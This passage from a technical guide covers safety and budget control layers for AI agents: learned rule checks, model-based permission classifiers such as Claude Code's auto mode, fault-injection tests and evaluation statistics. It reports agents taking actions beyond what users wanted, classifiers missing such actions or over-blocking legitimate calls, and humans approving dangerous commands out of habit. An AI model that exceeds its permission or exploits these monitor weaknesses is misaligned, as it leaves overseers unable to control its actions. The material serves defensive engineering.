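3. It uses these conditions to propose edits, such as an extra condition, an exception or another rule.
4. It keeps the best edit if the rules improve, and otherwise stops.

In one of the paper's examples, a rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use package managers (programs that download software), so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords without making a network call of the usual kind, so AutoSpec adds a second rule that flags any program that reads passwords and contacts an outside computer.

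Ma and colleagues compared the revised rules with the expert rules and with a language model that judged each run after reading ten labelled examples:

| | Code: false alarms | Code: missed | Robot: false alarms | Robot: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Language model | 0 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The expert rules were too strict for code and too lenient for the robot. The paper describes these as results on new runs, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, which suggests that they include runs AutoSpec had learned from. In a separate test on 30 percent of the runs, which were held back from learning, the revised rules missed 8 percent of unsafe code runs and raised no false alarms. For the robot, they missed 11 percent of unsafe runs, and one in five alarms was false. These rates are rough because only about 57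 code runs and 30 robot runs were held back.

AutoSpec can only combine conditions that a programmer has already written, and these tests used 16 to 24 per domain. It also checks each event separately, so if the order of events matters, a condition has to look up the history.

A person should review every new exception, because it permits something that the old rule blocked. The package-manager exception could also let an agent install malicious software. Ma and colleagues suggest that approvals during normal work can supply the labels. But users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If people approve dangerous actions out of habit, the program will learn to allow them. Labels from a careful review of a smaller sample would be safer.

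### Checking what the agent writes

An agent can break a rule without calling a tool, for example by promising a customer a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Code can't easily check such a message because the same promise can be worded in many ways.

In *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes if-then rules and describes each condition in plain English. One rule in the paper, from Singapore's railway regulations, bars people from chewing gum on railway premises. A model reads the text and decides whether each condition is true, false or unknown for each person mentioned. Code then applies the rules and looks for contradictions.

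The code can also derive a consequence of a model's output and query the original model about it. For example, if the output states that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, the code can multiply both numbers by ten and query the model on whether 151.2 is greater than 152. If the answer is no, it contradicts the first output.

The researchers tested the system on 304 short stories, of which 280 described a violation of the railway regulations. They counted a story as flagged if either the model alone or the rule check found a violation, so adding the check could only reduce misses and increase false alarms:

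| Model | Missed: alone | Missed: with rules | False alarms: alone | False alarms: with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7% | 6.0% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.0% | 12.8% | 0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 88.2% | 70.0% | 0% | 0% |

The rules were the same in every row, so the differences come from the models that read the stories. The logic is exact, but it gives a wrong result if the model misjudges a condition. These models are old, and current ones would probably miss less. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the test had only about two dozen safe stories.

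A researcher took three days to encode 31 of the 53 regulations, and each check took 1.6 to 5.3 seconds with most models. That delay is reasonable for a message that makes a commitment to a customer, but too long for every line an agent writes.

### Checks by code and checks by models

| | Code | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What it can judge | Only what its conditions describe | Wording, context and intent |
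| Same input twice | Same decision | Possibly different decisions |
| Cost | Milliseconds | Tokens, and often seconds |
| Typical mistake | A case that nobody anticipated | A misjudged meaning or permission |
| How to correct it | Edit a condition | Change the prompt and test again |

Kamath and colleagues compared both kinds of check on the shop's tasks, using Qwen3-32B as the agent. Their system, Agent-C, uses code to test whether the run could still end without breaking a rule if a proposed call went ahead. If it couldn't, the agent has to choose another call.

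| Check | Followed every rule | Completed the task and followed every rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a small judge model | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

With the judge model, the agent broke fewer rules but completed far fewer tasks than with no check, probably because the judge blocked many legitimate calls. The judge would have looked like a success if only violations had been measured. The code checks, by contrast, increased useful completions. An agent that has to go back and verify the customer can still finish a task that would otherwise have counted as a violation.

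The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from its design, and Agent-C's developers also wrote the rules for AgentSpec. AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline's tasks than Agent-C (38.7 percent against 35.8 percent). The judge has only 8 billion parameters, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which code immediately allows actions such as reading files or editing them within the project, and a model checks the rest, including shell commands. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

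The model first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. Only if it would block the action does it reason through the case. Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

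In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change isn't permission to overwrite the project's history.

Because dangerous calls are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even when the false-alarm rate is only 0.4 percent. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls the full check stops about eight dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Anthropic therefore returns each refusal to the agent with a reason instead of ending the run. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, a person takes over.

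A builder can weigh both errors together. Let d be the share of calls that are dangerous, m the share of those that the check misses, L the loss from a miss, b the share of harmless calls that it blocks, c the cost of a wrong refusal and k the price of the check. The expected loss per call is

$$d\,m\,L + (1-d)\,b\,c + k$$

Suppose d is 0.001 and a wrongly refused agent spends 3 cents finding another way. Ignoring the cost of the checks, the strict quick check alone is better than using both stages if a miss costs more than about $23. If each wrong refusal instead loses a task worth $1, that threshold rises to about $780. Strict checks are therefore much easier to justify when the agent can recover from a refusal.

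People aren't a reliable last resort if they have to approve everything. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the model check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline suggests that frequent prompts make people less attentive.

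Code should enforce every rule that can be stated exactly, such as a limit on refunds per order, and a model shouldn't be able to override those rules. A model can judge the remaining actions that could do harm. People should review only the few decisions where their judgment matters, with enough detail to decide. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them but only 3 percent of individual permission requests.

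Code rules can also be too broad. Many Claude Code users have created rules that allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost any command. Anthropic ignores such rules when the model check is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip that check.

### Reserving money for required checks

Rules and budgets can conflict when one action makes another compulsory. Suppose that after every refund, the agent must send a receipt, and a model must check its wording first. Processing the refund costs 2 cents, checking the wording costs 5 and sending the receipt costs 1. If the run has 7 cents left, an ordinary budget check allows the refund, which leaves 5 cents for follow-up work that costs 6. The layer must then exceed the budget or break the rule.

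It can avoid this by reserving money for the follow-up work before it allows the refund. As before, let S be the amount spent, R the amount reserved, w the worst-case cost of the next step and B the budget. Let q be the worst-case cost of everything that the step will make compulsory. The layer allows the step only if

$$S + R + w + q \le B$$

If the agent has 7 cents left, the layer blocks the refund, because 8 would be needed, and passes the case to staff. If it has 9 cents left, the layer allows the refund but reserves 6 cents for the receipt, which leaves the agent 1 cent for anything else until the receipt is sent. Agent-C can enforce follow-up rules, but its test of whether a run can still end properly doesn't include cost, so a builder would have to add that.

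Running out of money for a check is less dangerous when the check comes before the action rather than after it. If the agent spends so much on searches that it can't afford the identity check, the layer refuses the refund and no rule is broken, but the searches are wasted. Setting aside the cost of the check at the start of the run prevents this.

The same applies to limits on calls and time. An agent that uses its last permitted tool call to issue the refund can't send the receipt. If a required step must wait for approval, the reserve should also cover the added cost if the cache expires during the wait.

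The simplest solution is to have ordinary code do the follow-up work. If the refund tool sends a standard receipt itself, the agent can't skip it and no model has to check the wording. When the agent has to do the follow-up, the layer should reject any attempt to finish the run before that work is done. If the run has to stop early, the layer should list the unfinished work in its closing statement so that staff can complete it.

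## Testing the layer before relying on it

A builder should first check that the layer's limits and rules hold when something breaks, and then whether its decisions improve the agent's work. The order matters because a cost comparison means little if the layer counts spending wrongly.

### Injecting faults

The builder can run these tests without a real model by replacing the model, its provider and the tools with stand-ins, small programs that return scripted responses. Each test then costs almost nothing and has one correct result. The table assumes a layer that reserves the worst-case cost of every call and uses the loop detector described earlier.

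| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that always fails | The tool returns the same error each time, and the model keeps requesting it | The layer adds a warning after the second and third calls and ends the run after the fourth |
| A call that costs far more than expected | The provider reports a charge of 60 cents for a call that reserved 19 | The layer records 60 cents, reports the bad estimate and blocks any call that no longer fits |
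| Parallel calls near the limit | Five calls with a worst case of 20 cents each start together when 50 cents remain | The layer sends two calls and refuses three |
| A restart in mid-run | The builder kills the program while a call is in progress | The resumed run keeps the old total and the reservation, and doesn't repeat an unconfirmed action |
| A missing price | The agent requests a model that isn't on the price list | The layer refuses the call |

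The test with the failing tool needs a second version in which the model rewords its request each time. The loop detector will miss the repetition, so the cap on calls has to end the run.

A layer can't prevent the first overshoot when a call costs more than the amount reserved for it, but it should prevent a second. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes a one-cent ceiling that stopped two runs only after their estimated use had reached about 48 and 40 cents. The test's written protocol described the ceiling as a reservation, but according to the records, the program acted only after a run had crossed it.

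For the parallel test, the stand-in provider should hold back its replies until the layer has decided on all five calls. A layer that records spending only when a call ends will then send all five and fail the test. Without the delay, some calls may finish before others start, and the same layer could pass by luck.

The builder should repeat the restart test at several points, including between sending a refund and recording it. Docker's counters, which reset on a restart, would fail this test. The builder should also start the layer without its database and check that it refuses to send calls, as a safe layer would. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, its gateway enforces no budgets when it has no database.

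Another test checks that the agent's program sends no further requests after a refusal. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes a gateway that refuses calls over budget with the same error code providers use for rate limits, and LiteLLM uses that code too. Programs often respond to a rate limit by waiting and trying again, so a run that should have ended may keep sending requests until the budget resets.

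After the scripted tests, the builder can inject random faults into runs with the real model. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues did this with 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), giving each call a 20 percent chance of a timeout, server error or similar fault. Most models did almost as well as without faults. But the test program tried up to three times to recover from each fault, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so only about 2 percent of calls failed for good. The result is therefore little evidence of how an agent copes with a tool that stays broken.

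### How many runs without an overshoot

Scripted tests cover only the faults that someone thought of, so the builder also needs to count overshoots in ordinary runs. As in the earlier sample-size calculation for stopping rules, if n independent runs produce no overshoot, the builder can be 95 percent confident that the overshoot rate is below about 3/n.

Thirty runs without an overshoot support only the claim that the overshoot rate is below about 10 percent. With 300 such runs the bound falls to about 1 percent, and with 3,000 to about 0.1 percent. One overshoot in 300 runs raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, a company with 10,000 runs a day could have 100 overshoots daily, so 300 runs may not be enough.

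The test runs have to resemble real use, because repeating one easy task 300 times doesn't test the long runs in which calls are most expensive. The calculation bounds only how often overshoots happen, so the builder should also record the size of the largest one.

### Comparing at the same budget

To test the layer's decisions, the builder runs the agent on the same tasks with and without them. Both versions need the same hard spending cap, even the one without the layer's decisions.

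Suppose an agent solves 60 percent of tasks with a budget of 20 cents, and 70 percent with a control layer and a budget of 40 cents. The layer may have chosen better steps, or the larger budget may have given the agent more chances. If the agent solves 72 percent with 40 cents and without the layer, the layer's choices made the results worse.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that unequal computation explains many of the reported advantages of multi-agent systems. They gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent and the best multi-agent design 38.0 percent. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29.0 percent and the best multi-agent design 37.0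 percent.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reached a different result on exam questions. At comparable compute, two cooperative designs scored 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points higher than a vote over several answers from one model. The two papers used different questions and different single-agent baselines, so neither shows which design a builder should use. Builders should therefore compare systems at several budgets, on the tasks the agent will do.

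Systems with the same budget can use different amounts of it. With Gemini 2.5, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the budget they had requested, while the cooperative systems produced more text because they made several calls. The comparison should therefore count actual usage, including any model calls the layer makes for its own checks.

For each version, the builder should report the success rate, the cost per success, the spread of costs across repeated runs, and tail measures for the worst runs, like those in Lwin and Kumar's COBOL test.

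### Separating the message from the limit

A layer may tell the model its budget, cap its spending and choose its steps. If a builder adds all three at once, they can't tell which one helped. Ye and Tan's coding experiment has the same problem because it made several changes together. Testing the first two separately takes four groups of runs, or arms: one with neither, one that only tells the model its budget, one that only caps its spending, and one that does both.

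Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, on 136 short, buggy Python functions. Each arm had four runs per function. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. They added a fifth arm, a placebo, in which the capped model read a sentence saying the task was part of a batch of evaluations.

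| Arm | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Told only | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Capped only | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Both | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |
| Capped, with the placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |

The cap alone lowered the success rate by 20.0 points. In the four main arms, telling the model its budget raised the success rate by 2.9 points without a cap and 4.4 points with one. These gains don't show that the budget information helps, because an unrelated placebo sentence raised the capped model's success rate by 7.2 points. With the cap, the budget sentence did 2.8 points worse than the placebo (95 percent confidence interval, 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better).

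Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo sentence, and its mention of evaluations may have had its own effect. Still, anyone who tests a budget message should compare it with an unrelated message of the same length.

The cap reduced tokens per solved task about twelvefold, but the size of that reduction depends on the uncapped arm's emergency limit of 40,000 tokens. Of the 144 runs that failed in that arm, 136 continued until they reached the limit, and these runs used most of the arm's tokens. A lower limit would have made the reduction smaller. The uncapped arm also solved 109 more tasks, at about 47,000 extra tokens each, or about 5 cents at $1 per million tokens. If a person would otherwise have to fix those bugs, the cap was far too tight.

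The result for messages may not apply to agents with more room to plan. In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, a live token counter made no meaningful difference to the success rate or spending of a GPT-5.4 coding agent. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents need outside limits. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found gains from a notice that counted tool calls. Nabi and colleagues suggest a possible reason: a model can count its remaining actions but can't easily track its tokens.

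Once the builder knows which of the four arms works best, they can add step selection to that arm and compare results with and without it. It is also useful to compare the layer with one that refuses the same share of optional steps at random. If random refusals save as much money with no greater loss of success, the layer's estimates add nothing. Replaying recorded runs is a cheaper first test of a stopping rule, but it can't show what an agent would do after a refusal.

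### How many repeats a comparison needs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, settings and agent program ten times each on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the researchers set the models to always pick the most likely next token.

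Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between repeats, and δ the difference the builder wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

repeats of the whole test. The typical σ was 1.5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes two repeats, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

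A smaller set of tasks gives noisier scores. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, σ would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a 5-point difference would take eight repeats. Repeats reduce only the variation between runs, so the builder needs more tasks to learn whether a result holds for new tasks.

### Consistency over repeated attempts

An average success rate of 50 percent could mean that an agent always solves the same half of the tasks, or that it solves each task half the time. The first agent is easier to manage because a layer can learn which tasks to send to a person.

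One way to tell them apart is to estimate the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If c of m recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for two attempts is 54 percent. The builder then averages the estimates over all tasks.

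Raising an agent's average success rate to the power k usually gives the wrong figure for its chance of succeeding in all k attempts. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4 percent of problems on a single attempt, so this method predicts about a 0.5 percent chance of solving a problem in all five attempts. The actual chance averaged 15.5 percent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that the power rule requires independent runs. Applied to an average, the rule also requires every task to be equally hard, but this agent solved some problems nearly every time.

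In *Bank-World* (2026), models attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each:

| Model | Never succeeded | Succeeded sometimes | Succeeded all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 8 tasks | 11 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Gemini | 6 tasks | 19 tasks | 0 tasks |

The Gemini model completed more of the tasks at least once, but a bank could rely on the Opus model for six of them. Retrying would help Gemini more if a check can recognise a correct result and a failed attempt does no harm.

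Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with a score for each task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so builders should always report the success rate with it. When calculated from few runs, the score is too high on average. With five runs, an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

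They also measure how much resource use varies between runs of the same task, which matters more for setting a budget. Resource use varied widely on open-ended research tasks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, so a layer with rules about the order of actions needs testing on many repeats of the same task.

Consistency can also depend on whether the right decision is to stop or go ahead. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on tasks where it should stop than on tasks where it should go ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. A single consistency score would hide this difference, so builders should report consistency on stopping decisions separately.

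### Retesting after a change

The scripted fault tests use few resources, so the builder can run them after every change. The comparisons use real models, so the builder should repeat them only when a change could affect the agent's or the layer's decisions.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model | Success, cost and consistency; routing and stopping thresholds; the effect of budget messages |
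| Price | The price list, worst-case reservations and break-even calculations; any learned policy trained on the old prices |
| Tool | Failures, result sizes and duplicate actions; every rule that reads the tool's name or inputs |
| Prompt | Success and cost, even after a small edit |
| Framework or gateway | All fault tests, with the production settings |

A model change can affect the layer's own judgments as well as the agent's. Ramp tested models that decided whether to give a coding run more money, using 100 runs that had exhausted their budgets. When the prompt included wrong advice from a supposed colleague, Claude Opus 4.6 decided correctly in 52 percent of cases and Opus 4.7 in 34 percent. With correct advice, Opus 4.6 decided correctly in 64 percent of cases and Opus 4.7 in 90 percent. Upgrading from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 would have made the layer much more dependent on the quality of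 the advice.

Software updates can change which limit applies. In LiteLLM, a key that belongs to a team is normally limited only by the team's budgets. Version 1.94.0 also enforced the key owner's personal budget, and version 1.95.0 removed that check. A builder who relied on the personal limit would have lost it in the upgrade.

Because agents vary between runs, a retest should require a minimum success rate rather than identical output. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of succeeding in at least 95 percent of runs. For limits and exact rules, however, a single unexplained violation is enough to fail the test.

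### Records that explain a decision

For every request that the layer refuses or allows, it should save enough information for someone to repeat the decision later:

```text
run:        8841, step 14, research agent
request:    web search for "2026 tariff on steel pipe"
decision:   refused
reason:     worst-case cost does not fit the budget
budget:     limit $2.00, spent $1.71, reserved $0.19
estimate:   $0.15
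versions:   layer 3.2, rules 17, prices of 1 December 2026
next:       agent answered from existing evidence
```

The amounts add up to $2.05, so a reviewer can confirm that the refusal was correct. For a refusal based on a rule, the record should name the rule and the facts that triggered it. For one based on a model's judgment, it should include the model's version, prompt and full response. Microsoft also recommends tagging every call with its run and the part of the agent loop that made it, which shows where the money went.

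The reason a run stopped should be recorded separately from its result. In Docker's test reports, a run can pass its checks even if it stopped because it exceeded its budget. The report lists the limit, the amount used and the setting someone would have to change.

A record also has to show which program produced the final answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined a public collection of failed runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute most of these failures to a different agent.

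The last few steps are rarely enough to explain a failure. In the 95 failed runs that the paper analysed in detail, using a language model to annotate them, the original mistake typically occurred 18 percent of the way through. Builders should therefore keep complete records of all failed or stopped runs, and of a random sample of successful ones for comparison.
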